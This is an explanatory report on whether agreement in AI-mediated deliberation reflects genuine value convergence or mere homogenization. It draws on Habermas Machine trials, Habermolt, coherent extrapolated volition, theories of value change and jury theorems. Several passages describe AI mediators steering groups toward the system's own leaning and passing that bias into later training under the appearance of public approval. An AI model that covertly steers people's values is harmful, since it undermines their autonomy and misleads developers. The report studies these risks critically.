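# Genuine value convergence and homogenization in AI-mediated deliberation

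## What the question is and the terms it needs

AI-mediated deliberation is discussion of a shared question in which an AI system summarises, drafts, moderates, advises or prompts people to reflect. Most such systems run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and their developers hope to ease a long-standing limit on how many people can take part in a public discussion. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen members of the public work through a policy question together. These assemblies typically seat between 50 and 200 people, according to *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper in favour of AI-mediated deliberation. Software can take in thousands of contributions. People who deliberate with its help often end with views closer together than when they began. It is harder to find out whether they have thought their values through or have only come to resemble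 one another.

In one session, five people in the United Kingdom discussed compulsory voting with the Habermas Machine as their mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built and tested this system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Each participant wrote a short opinion in private. The system turned the opinions into several draft group statements, and the participants ranked the drafts, criticised the winner and ranked a revised set. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes the session. The winning draft acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but mainly opposed it. It also proposed that the government pay for ways of raising turnout without coercion, which none of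 the five had suggested. The revision changed only details. By the end, four of the five thought the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The fifth still disagreed and had stopped contributing by the critique stage.

### Five routes to the same agreement

At least five different things could have happened in that group.

1. The members weighed the same reasons. Someone who favoured fines read the case against coercion, found it stronger than their own case, and changed sides.

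2. They learned the same facts. One opinion might have included a figure on how far fines raise turnout, and the others adjusted to it without any change in what they care about. The figure need not have been true. The Habermas Machine does no fact-checking, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

3. They conformed. The participants never met, but each could guess from the group statement where the others stood. People do move on such cues, even when the other party is a machine. In the experiment behind *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants changed their attitudes more if an AI agent in the same conversation had already accepted the persuader's case than if the agent held out. Their acceptance jumped in the third turn, when the agent gave way.

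4. They followed the AI's own leaning. The system wrote every draft, and the turnout proposal came from it and from nobody in the group.

5. They approved wording vague enough for everyone. A supporter and an opponent of fines can both sign a call for higher turnout. In the trials by Tessler and colleagues, participants said they had moved closer to the group in about 30% of rounds, yet in about 67% they picked the group's statement as the best expression of their view. Some of them may have found their existing opinion well put. Others may have signed because the text committed them to little.

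Several of these can be at work at once, even in one person.

Surveying people before and after the discussion will not distinguish genuine convergence from homogenization. Suppose five people rate the sentence "The state should fine non-voters" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their answers go from 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 to 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5. The average falls from 4.6 to 3.0, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, falls from about 1.9 to 1.1. Tessler and colleagues use a coarser index, the difference between the shares of the group on each side, which here rises from 20 to 60 percentage points. A good argument could have produced these changes, but so could a false statistic, a wish to fit in or a slanted draft. Vague wording could also have produced them, if people answered the second survey with the group's milder statement still in mind. More participants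 would make the estimate of the shift more precise but would not help identify its cause.

An experiment gives evidence that equally strong agreement can have opposite origins. For *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had players describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, players in random pairs wrote their own descriptions and then saw their partner's. The researchers varied the share of players that were language-model agents and scored agreement by the similarity of the final descriptions. All-human groups scored 0.695, and groups in which one in eight players was an agent scored 8% higher. The score dropped well below the human level when agents made up a third or a half of the group, then recovered to 0.725 at three quarters.

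Judged by their scores alone, the agreement in groups with few agents and the agreement in groups with many would look like the same phenomenon. In groups with few agents, the humans led, and their descriptions drew on familiar things, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". In groups with many, the humans had moved towards the agents, and the shared vocabulary was "triangle" and "square". About 80% of the expressions in the human-led agreement used a real-world analogy, compared with 5% in the agent-led agreement. The experiment shows that similar scores can reflect different kinds of agreement. It doesn't show how far people would yield on a moral question, because naming a shape is a matter of convention and nobody has deep commitments about it.

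In this report, convergence is a fall in the spread of people's positions, whatever caused it. Homogenization is convergence that comes from social pressure, a shared source or a shared tool rather than from weighing reasons. Extrapolation means working out what people would value if they knew more and had reflected further, by standards they themselves accept. Researchers can measure convergence by comparing two surveys, but extrapolation concerns a condition that nobody has reached yet. Since people who reflected well might still disagree as much as they did at the start, convergence is at best evidence of what they would value.

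### Disagreements of fact and of value

Learning the same facts is an awkward case because it can change everyone's answer without changing anyone's values. Whether fines raise turnout is a question of fact, while whether it is wrong to punish people for not voting is a question of value. Someone who stops supporting fines after hearing that they don't work has changed their mind about the policy but not their values.

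Most policy questions involve both facts and values. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the dispute over how the United States allocated kidneys for transplant in the early 2000s. The system took into account how long a patient had waited and how many years of life a transplant was expected to add. Doctors can estimate the added years, but no estimate settles whether it is fair to put older patients further back because they have fewer years to gain, or how much weight urgency should have. After 20 years, public consultation produced a formula with ten variables.

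A single rating of a policy combines a factual judgement with a moral one. People with opposed values can give the same rating because they expect different consequences, and they may stop agreeing when one of them learns something new. People who share every value can also give opposite ratings if their expectations differ. Agreement on a policy is therefore weak evidence of agreement on values unless someone has also asked what each person thinks the policy would do.

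### What each kind of tool does to the flow of information

The tools differ in who gets to read whose words, and the likely routes to agreement differ with them.

In caucus mediation, each participant privately gives their opinions to a mediator, such as the Habermas Machine, which returns one text to all of them. This removes some of the pressure of meeting in person, because nobody has to defend an unpopular view face to face. It also means that participants learn about one another only through the mediator. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects on democratic grounds that the design confines participants to an individual, private space and reduces their part to producing and rating opinions.

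An opinion map shows who agrees with whom on what, without changing people's words. On Polis, the best-known example, participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups people who vote alike. A summariser uses a language model to compress thousands of contributions into new text, so it has to leave some things out. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that such summaries under-represent minority views and change with the order in which the model receives the contributions.

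Personal advisers work with one person at a time, before or during the discussion. Tessler and colleagues (2026) imagine an "expert on tap" that answers questions and counters misinformation. If everyone in the group consults the same adviser, it becomes a common source, meaning one adviser, summary or model that many people rely on and whose errors they therefore share. The members may then arrive at the discussion already agreeing, each believing they reached their view independently.

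A writing aid changes how a person's opinion sounds to the group, but it need not change the opinion itself. Enríquez and colleagues describe an experiment in which suggested rephrasings improved partisan conversations without shifting policy attitudes. A reflection prompt, by contrast, is supposed to add no outside content. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave participants seven minutes with a chatbot before a three-person discussion. The chatbot's instructions were to stay neutral and to help people state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. People who wanted facts had to look them up themselves. In this condition opinions changed after the chatbot conversation, while in the others they changed after the group discussion. Group pressure cannot explain a change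 that came before the group met, which leaves honest reflection or some steering through the choice of questions as possible explanations.

AI delegates can deliberate in a person's absence, so positions can converge without anyone changing their mind or noticing. On Habermolt, a public platform that Low, Duys and colleagues built and studied in *HABERMOLT* (2026), an agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then writes opinions and ranks statements in discussions the user may never hear about. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic. The size of this gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions were of the second kind. Chance is a less likely explanation for the repetition in one discussion, where 36 of 54 agent-written opinions opened with the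 same phrase. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

### Finding agreement and writing it

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers consensus among positions people have put forward from AI that generates consensus statements. Partisans tend to think their opponents are more extreme than they are, and the first kind can correct this by mapping actual opinions and showing both sides that they already agree on a good deal. This works even if nobody changes position, so there may be agreement without convergence. The second kind writes a new text for people to accept. Enríquez and colleagues think this risks replacing the group's judgement with the machine's.

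The turnout proposal in the compulsory voting session is clearly a case of written agreement, but not obviously a bad one. Human mediators suggest compromises too, and a person may recognise a new idea as just what they wanted. Tessler and colleagues defend the practice in their 2026 paper by arguing that the drafts are only proposals, which participants can criticise and reject. They also aim for something weaker than shared belief, which they call "common ground". The term comes from linguistics and covers what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding it as a deep personal belief. Such acceptance is enough for a committee to move to its next item, but it is poor evidence of what the members value, because any of the five routes could have produced it.

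Vague wording also matters most in written agreement. Tessler and colleagues expect that a system aiming only for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and concluded that the more closely a statement represents everyone, the less a policymaker can do with it. They state this more firmly than their results support. Two language models judged the statements. Both gave the platform's own voting method low scores for practical detail, and much higher scores to a single model told to be specific. But one judge rated the specific statements far less representative of the agents than the platform's, while the other rated them almost as representative. The comparison covered ten discussions, and no human users rated the statements.

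Finding agreement is not neutral either, because a person or an algorithm decides which statements people see. Almost everyone may also approve a statement without having thought about it.

### Why the cause matters for AI alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would actually want them to have. Some proposals take those goals from considered human agreement. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition, which holds that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Anthropic recently made a related proposal in the document that describes the character it intends for its Claude models. If there is a true ethics that binds every rational agent, the company hopes Claude will be good by that standard. If there is none, it wants Claude to be good according to a "basin of consensus" that would emerge from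 the "endorsed growth and extrapolation" of humanity's moral traditions. The word "endorsed" matters because people could also reach a consensus through one system drafting all their statements, and that consensus would be hard to leave.

Developers have already used public agreement to train models. Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. On Polis, participants voted on listed rules or added their own, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The company reported high consensus on most statements, along with two distinct opinion groups, and drew up 75 principles to train a model on. Some of the worries above don't apply here, because the agreement was found in participants' votes rather than written for them. But it was not especially considered, since the average participant cast only 34 votes, about 3% of the number of statements, and a Polis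 vote records a person's first reaction to a statement.

Adding deliberation is the natural remedy, and AI is a cheap way to provide it, but using AI reintroduces the five routes. Suppose an AI mediator leans slightly towards one answer on asylum policy, and its drafts move thousands of groups in that direction. A developer who trains the next model on what those groups agreed will pass the old model's leaning on to the new one, and that leaning will now appear to have public approval.

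## When a changed value is still the person's own

Suppose someone enters a mediated discussion opposed to admitting more refugees and leaves in favour. They may have learned something about what they value, or the mediator may have led them to a view they would not have reached on their own. We need a standard for good changes of mind to tell these apart. The standard can't be that nobody else influenced the change, since people get most of their values from parents, friends, teachers and books.

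Some philosophers judge whether a changed value is still the person's own by what the person would think after ideal reflection, and others by how the change came about. Coherent extrapolated volition takes the first, forward-looking approach and explicitly includes social influence.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), a researcher on AI alignment, proposed extrapolated volition as the goal for a future AI far more capable than people. He illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred thinks it is in box A and asks for box A, which would not help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out, from what he is like now, what he would choose if he were in a better position to choose.

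For humanity as a whole the definition has eight clauses. Four describe the better position:

- "Knew more" corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's about the boxes.
- "Thought faster" covers longer and cleverer thinking. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" removes motives that people disown. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says Steve is dangerous, when in fact Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.
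- "Had grown up farther together" adds the effect that people would have on one another.

The last of these matters most for deliberation. Yudkowsky wants to know what people would become together, rather than what each would become after making every decision alone. People argue with, admire and shame one another, and some of their kindness comes from that. On this account, the fact that other people brought about a new opinion doesn't count against it. A participant who softens on asylum after listening to someone who fled a war may be doing what the clause describes.

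Yudkowsky's extrapolation may leave out some of the ways ideas spread, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" limits the process to the desires that people would want it to use. The process would therefore exclude a wish to fit in for anyone who would not want that wish to settle their view on asylum, but include it for someone who, on reflection, thinks keeping the peace with neighbours is worth a concession. Another clause, on interpretation, lets the whole process rewrite or replace itself.

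The two remaining clauses limit what the AI may do by requiring that the extrapolation converge and that people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Yudkowsky offers three measures for this, which he calls ad hoc. Spread is how unpredictable a volition is, such as when there is only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree, at medium distance you would need long education and argument, and at long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

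Coherence is then strong agreement among volitions that have little muddle or spread, without strong opposition. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant descendants would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a good reason to stop people destroying it but a poor reason to fill our lives with it. Where volitions are too chaotic, the AI may conclude that humanity wants nothing coherent. It must not guess, and instead leaves the matter open, calls a programmer or shuts down. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky demoted the detailed rules about how much agreement an action needs, because they might make the programmers' first design too hard to replace, but he kept the ban on forcing an answer.

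Yudkowsky expected a fair amount of coherence because many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. This is a conjecture, and coherence would not guarantee decency. He admits that 80% of extrapolated humanity might agree to disenfranchise the other 20%. His only safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the result and can switch the system off.

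Much of this design is for a machine that can model minds far more accurately than AI mediators can. For ordinary helpers, Yudkowsky sets a stricter rule. They should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. A mediator that drafts a statement for five people is in the helper's position, so it should extrapolate only a little and take a refusal as final. Yudkowsky also thought that a system like the one he designed should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. AI mediators and advisers do talk to people, so their users are growing up together with a machine as well as with one another. The 2004 definition doesn't specify whether the extrapolation should include the machine's influence.

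### Advisers, equilibrium and full consideration

Philosophers had already developed similar ideas about individuals. In an ideal-adviser theory, what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of them would want for them. Peter Railton gave the standard example in *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk, but he is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The adviser recommends what suits Lonnie in his present state, which may differ from what the adviser would choose for himself.

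Railton's theory doesn't imply that different people's advisers will agree, since Lonnie's adviser starts from Lonnie. Michael Smith, however, held in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would advise, and that all fully rational people would give the same advice for the same circumstances. Without such convergence, he thought, there would be no reasons of this kind. As grounds for optimism, he pointed to disputes that moral argument has helped end, such as the one over slavery. These cases are encouraging but ambiguous, because wars, laws and social pressure also helped end the disputes. David Sobel's "Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?" (1999) challenged Smith's expectation of convergence.

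John Rawls described a method for reaching what he called reflective equilibrium. People start from the moral judgements they make when calm and with nothing to gain, look for principles that would explain them, and revise whichever judgements or principles seem weaker until the two fit. The equilibrium is "wide" if they have also considered the main rival theories and the arguments for them, and "narrow" if they have only made their initial opinions consistent. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium. A group whose members read only one another's opinions, or only a summary of them, can reach a narrow equilibrium at best.

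Political scientists use a more modest standard, the full-consideration attitude, which is the attitude a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. It concerns one question at a time, such as whether to build a wind farm, and doesn't require deciding whether the attitude is morally correct. Researchers can't observe it, but they can ask whether a discussion brought people closer to it, and those who study deliberative polls have built measures on that idea. Full consideration could also increase disagreement, since some people may agree now only because they haven't thought about the matter.

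### Whether reflection has a single end point

All these accounts assume there is something definite a person would think after enough reflection. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that an approach based on fully informed preferences is unworkable. To compare the lives open to someone, the adviser has to know what each would be like, and some of that knowledge seems to come only from living them. *Against utilitarianism*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern's reconstruction of the argument, distinguishes two kinds of adviser. A serial adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all. But remembering earlier lives changes how it experiences later ones, since someone who has been a concert pianist can't find out what it is like to hear a piano for the first time. An adviser with amnesia forgets each life before the next begins, so its verdicts come from different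 lives at different times and may conflict.

Gwern replies that the argument requires an adviser that never errs, a standard no moral theory could meet. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern discusses, suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, much as people rank ice-cream flavours. Another reply is that an adviser could judge a life well from facts about it, without living it. These replies are more convincing as defences of a method for estimating what is good for someone than as defences of a definition of it. If the adviser's verdict is what makes something good, there is no independent fact for a rough verdict to approximate. Deliberation needs only an estimate, and participants who hear from a nurse and a patient about assisted dying will judge better than before, even though they have lived neither life.

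More troublingly, people's starting views and the order in which they encounter evidence may determine what they conclude. For example, identical twins who are undecided about assisted dying might each spend a month in a hospice and read disability campaigners' case against legalisation, but in opposite orders. They would end with the same information, but each might interpret the second body of evidence in light of the first, and they might reach opposite conclusions without either seeming to have made a mistake.

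It is hard to judge which of the twins followed the better procedure without already assuming what makes a procedure better. Full information alone doesn't determine how much weight to give a tidy principle against a strong intuition. The person's present views about how to reflect might determine this, but those views can be confused or mistaken, and some people would choose never to hear the other side. Their idealised views about how to reflect would be a better guide, but identifying them already requires a procedure. The approval of people who have been through a procedure is weak evidence for it, because people who had been successfully brainwashed would also approve of what was done to them.

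The same difficulty arises for groups. In *CEV*, a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, one participant called it an order-of-operations problem. They feared that extrapolation would make people's wishes diverge more, so they suggested it might be better to find humanity's coherent wishes first and extrapolate only those. AI mediators come close to working in that order, because they look for a statement acceptable to people as they are now. This makes agreement easier to find, but it may fix in place something the participants would have dropped after more thought.

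Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions could lead to different stable end points, and is content if all of them are good places to live. He would let the designers try a few definitions, but thinks that trying sixteen to find a result they like would be gerrymandering. Philosophers sympathetic to idealisation reply instead that some vagueness is tolerable. Almost every reasonable route may lead the twins to reject coercing patients, even if different routes lead to different views on legalisation. The twins can then rely on their conclusion about coercion whichever of these routes they take. On legalisation, they still have to choose after reflecting, and they can treat their possible future selves as advisers whom they need not obey.

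The order in which people hear the arguments also matters in practice. If one AI system presents the arguments to thousands of groups in the same order, the groups may all reach the end point which that order favours, and their agreement will look more robust than it is.

### Changes with a bad history

Backward-looking accounts avoid the question of where reflection ends. John Christman, a philosopher of autonomy, asks whether a person would reject a value on learning how they came to have it. A man who learns that he picked up his politics from his father may keep them, but if he learns that his hostility to refugees began with a faked video, he may well want to be rid of it. A value can pass this test even if the person didn't choose it and its history wasn't ideal.

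A thoroughly manipulated person may look back on their indoctrination with gratitude. Christman therefore adds that whatever produced the value must not also have damaged the person's ability to reflect on it. This condition helps with drugs and cults, but it helps less when an AI system has spent months shaping which considerations its user finds relevant, because that can happen without damaging any particular ability.

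Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* applies a similar idea to AI. It argues that human values can change, that only some changes are legitimate, and that AI systems increasingly affect how values change. Legitimacy here depends on how the value changed, not on the new value's merits. In Ammann's example, one person suspects that jazz has something to offer and goes to concerts until they love it, while another comes to love it through a cult's psychological techniques and drugs. The first person could have slowed down, stopped or turned back at any point, and Ammann provisionally treats this control as a mark of legitimacy. A third person, whose love of jazz grew out of a video platform's recommendations, falls somewhere in between.

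This criterion can be too strict, since people sometimes willingly enter a process that they can't leave halfway, such as a demanding treatment for addiction. It can also be too easy to satisfy formally. Users of the Habermas Machine can criticise and reject its drafts, but they can't reject a framing they have never thought to question. Habermolt let people revise the opinions that agents wrote for them, and very few did. Ammann also warns against the opposite error of AI systems preventing legitimate change. An assistant that always argues from its user's recorded values would never manipulate them into new values, but it might make it harder for them to outgrow their old ones.

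### The case for lasting disagreement

Pluralists doubt that good reflection should aim at agreement. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe sees conflict over values as a permanent part of politics. She calls the pursuit of a universal rational consensus "the real threat to democracy" because it hides the exclusion of those who lose. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, set this view beside Iris Marion Young's complaint that appeals to the common good tend to favour the powerful. Mouffe wants opponents to treat one another as adversaries with a legitimate position instead of enemies. But she rejects positions that subordinate other people, so her view still requires some agreement about which positions belong in the debate.

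Dryzek and Niemeyer build on this concession. They distinguish consensus on values, beliefs or preferences from meta-consensus, which is agreement about which values are legitimate, which beliefs are credible, and what the real options are. People can reach it and still disagree about what to do. Their main example is a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia, where they found three camps:

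| Camp | What matters most | Expected effect of the road | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The local community | Benefits the community | Keep it |
| Preservationists | The environment | Harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | Benefits the environment | Keep it |

Optimists share the Pragmatists' position on the road but put a different value first. They put the same value first as the Preservationists, who take the opposite position on the road. No camp was hostile to the others' values, so they had a meta-consensus on values from the start, although many participants thought the community could gain only if the environment was harmed.

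A citizens' jury of twelve then discussed the road. Before the discussion, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four jurors. Afterwards, seven wanted to close the road. The jurors had come to doubt that it gave the community much useful access, and to take more seriously the claim that any open road would invite development. They moved to one end of the range of options rather than to the middle, and their changed beliefs give a reason for the move that a count of preferences would not show.

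People can agree on considerations even when their conflict is much deeper. In Colorado, a mediator brought together 60 to 70 people, among them gay activists and fundamentalist Christians, to advise the state on HIV. They agreed in writing that prevention should suit communities with a range of moral perspectives, and they accepted measures that one side or the other disliked, including moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men. Neither side changed its values, and an argument began afterwards over whether being gay is a lifestyle choice.

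Meta-consensus can come about in a bad way too. Before a deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, people already largely agreed on how to order the options. Dryzek and Niemeyer think politicians may have produced this agreement by presenting the choice as one between elites and ordinary people. After deliberation, people agreed just as much, but they now ordered the options from monarchy to republic. The researchers who ran the analysis instead attributed the earlier agreement to the issue's prominence, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

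*The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) adds a second aim, inter-subjective rationality. A group has it when people who share preferences also share the relevant reasons, and people who differ in one also differ in the other. The Pragmatists and Optimists fall short because they want the same thing for different reasons. A group that signed a vague statement for five incompatible reasons would also fall short.

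### What convergence would mean

If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, convergence can be evidence of them, as agreement among witnesses is evidence of what happened. David Enoch argues that idealisation makes most sense on this picture. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not matter. Enoch uses this point against theories in which people's responses constitute value, and returns to it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel. Agreement among witnesses is stronger evidence if they saw the event separately than if they heard about it from one another, a difference that jury theorems make precise.

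For Smith, a claim about reasons is correct partly because fully rational people would converge on it, and no actual group is fully rational. Agreement among real people after a discussion is at most weak evidence of what fully rational people would agree on, and it is weaker still if the agreement came from a shared mediator's drafts. Convergence has a more practical role in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Coherence permits the AI to act on humanity's behalf, but Yudkowsky denies that the result would have moral authority over anyone who disagreed with it.

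On Railton's view, and for researchers who use full-consideration attitudes, two people may each be correct about their own good and still want different things. Convergence is therefore neither evidence of a common truth nor part of what makes a value right. An AI mediator could leave five people as divided as before and still have helped each of them, if each now held a view closer to the one they would reach with more knowledge and time.

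## Jury theorems: what agreement shows when people are not independent

Jury theorems are mathematical results about how likely a group is to choose the right answer, given how accurate its members are and how strongly their mistakes are correlated. They quantify the difference between agreement among witnesses who saw an event separately and among those who heard about it from one another.

### Condorcet's theorem

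The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two answers, exactly one of which is correct, and it has two conditions:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half.
- Independence: once the truth of the matter is fixed, one voter's error makes another's no more likely.

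If both conditions hold, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to reach a correct majority, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. (Group sizes are odd, to avoid ties.)

Suppose 101 people vote independently on whether fining non-voters raises turnout, and each has a 0.6 chance of being right. On average 60.6 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority has about a 0.98 chance of being right. If each voter had only a 0.4 chance of being right, the majority's chance would be about 0.02.

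Condorcet's theorem implies that the majority of a very large group will almost always be right, even if each member is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, consider 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time. By the theorem, their majority would be wrong in about one of every eight billion decisions. Real electorates are plainly not that reliable, so Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that one of the theorem's conditions must usually fail, and they think it is independence.

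### Why independence is conditional on the truth

Competent people's votes can't be completely independent, because they all respond to the same truth. Suppose there is a 50% chance that fines raise turnout, and two people are each right 60% of the time. Before either votes, there is a 50% chance that the second will say yes. If the first says yes, that chance rises to 52%, because yes is now more likely to be true. The theorem allows this link, which comes from the voters' competence, but no other. If we already know that fines raise turnout, learning that the first person was wrong should not change the 60% chance that the second is right.

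A secret ballot doesn't guarantee that votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes votes that don't affect one another from votes that are uncorrelated. Voters who never meet may still have read the same report, learned the same concepts or sat in the same noisy room. Each is a common cause that pushes several votes the same way. Participants in a Habermas Machine session never see one another, but they all read the same draft, which is another common cause.

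In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992) and later papers, Krishna Ladha showed that shared information typically makes votes correlated even when jurors don't influence each other, and proved jury theorems that hold despite some correlation. In many such theorems, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, but dependence makes this happen more slowly.

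*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that shared evidence can have a worse effect than that, by limiting how accurate a jury of any size can be. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. If each juror could gather separate evidence, a large enough jury would overcome this accident. But jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to interpret that evidence as an ideal observer would, but here an ideal observer would also convict. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in 10% of cases, no jury can be right more than 90% of the time. If guilt and innocence were also equally likely beforehand, even a unanimous guilty verdict leaves at least a 10% chance that the defendant is innocent.

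*Independent Opinions* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) extends the argument about shared evidence to every common cause of voters' opinions, including the weather if it affects everyone's mood. If voters don't influence one another directly, their opinions are independent once all the common causes are held fixed. Holding only the truth fixed makes them independent if the truth is the only common cause, which is rare.

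### Why competence and independence are hard to justify together

Holding the common causes fixed restores independence but makes the competence assumption harder to justify. Dietrich (2008) argues this using the example of a panel of judges in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*.

Within one particular trial, with its own witnesses, fingerprints and deliberations, the remaining differences between the judges are private matters, such as who slept badly, so independence is plausible. But the judges are competent on this case only if the evidence points to the truth, and probably aren't if it misleads. We can't tell which is true without already knowing whether the defendant did it.

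Across all the trials that come before the court, misleading cases are presumably a minority, so it is reasonable to think the judges are right more often than not. But their votes are not independent, because some trials are more misleading than others. If we know the defendant is guilty and 99 of the first 100 judges have voted to acquit, we should suspect misleading evidence and expect the next judge to acquit as well. People who find both competence and independence obvious are usually thinking of many trials when they defend competence and of one trial when they defend independence.

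The mistake can reverse the theorem's conclusion. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann's 2012 paper, each voter gets the easy half of the questions right 99% of the time and the hard half right 49% of the time. Each voter is therefore right 74% of the time overall, which seems competent enough, and a small group does about as well. But a very large group gets almost every easy question right and almost every hard question wrong, so its accuracy falls to about 50%, well below that of a single voter.

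To avoid such cases, Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's competence condition with a weaker one. Voters' chance of being right must be any given distance above one half at least as often as it is the same distance below. For example, questions on which they are right 60% of the time must be at least as common as questions on which they are right 40% of the time. Larger groups then do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches only the share of questions that are easy, plus half the share on which voters are as likely to be right as wrong. In another of their examples, a government asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and they all rely on the same reassuring bank balance sheets. If 80% of the questions put to such panels are easy, a huge panel will be right on those and wrong on the other 20%, and it will be nearly unanimous in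 both cases.

### One adviser for everyone

An AI adviser that everyone consults is a common cause of the same kind. Suppose the 101 voters on turnout can all ask one adviser that is right with probability 0.8. Each voter follows it with probability 0.5 and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is still right with probability 0.6.

This raises each voter's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70, halfway between their own and the adviser's, but it makes the majority less accurate. When the adviser is right, each voter is right with probability 0.8, so the majority is almost certainly right. When the adviser is wrong, each voter is right only if they ignore it and also judge well, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the majority is almost certainly wrong. The majority is therefore right about 80% of the time, the same as the adviser, down from 98%.

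The damage depends on how many people follow the adviser:

| Probability of following the adviser | Accuracy of one voter | Majority of 101 voters | Majority of a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In a very large group, the majority stops being reliable when more than one person in six follows the adviser. At one in six, voters are right exactly half the time when the adviser is wrong (5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5), and with more followers they are right less often. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives the general condition. The majority remains reliable as the group grows if the probability of following the adviser is below Δp/(1 + Δp), where Δp is a voter's chance of choosing the right answer unaided minus their chance of choosing the wrong one. Here Δp is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which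 again gives one in six. The adviser's accuracy determines how often the majority goes wrong, but not how many followers it takes to make the majority unreliable. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states more generally that shared errors leave a permanent risk of a wrong majority exactly when they can push the group below chance.

The correlation between votes gives another view of the loss. It is 0 if one voter's being right says nothing about another's, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. In this example, the covariance between two voters is 0.5² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the variance of one vote is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the correlation, r, is about 0.19. A group of n voters then has an effective size of

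n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A group's effective size is the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary as much as the group's does. For these 101 voters it is about five. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective size can never exceed 1/r, or about 5.3 here, where r is the correlation between two voters' votes. Effective size is only a rough guide to accuracy, since five independent voters who were each right 70% of the time would have a correct majority 84% of the time, compared with 80% for this group.

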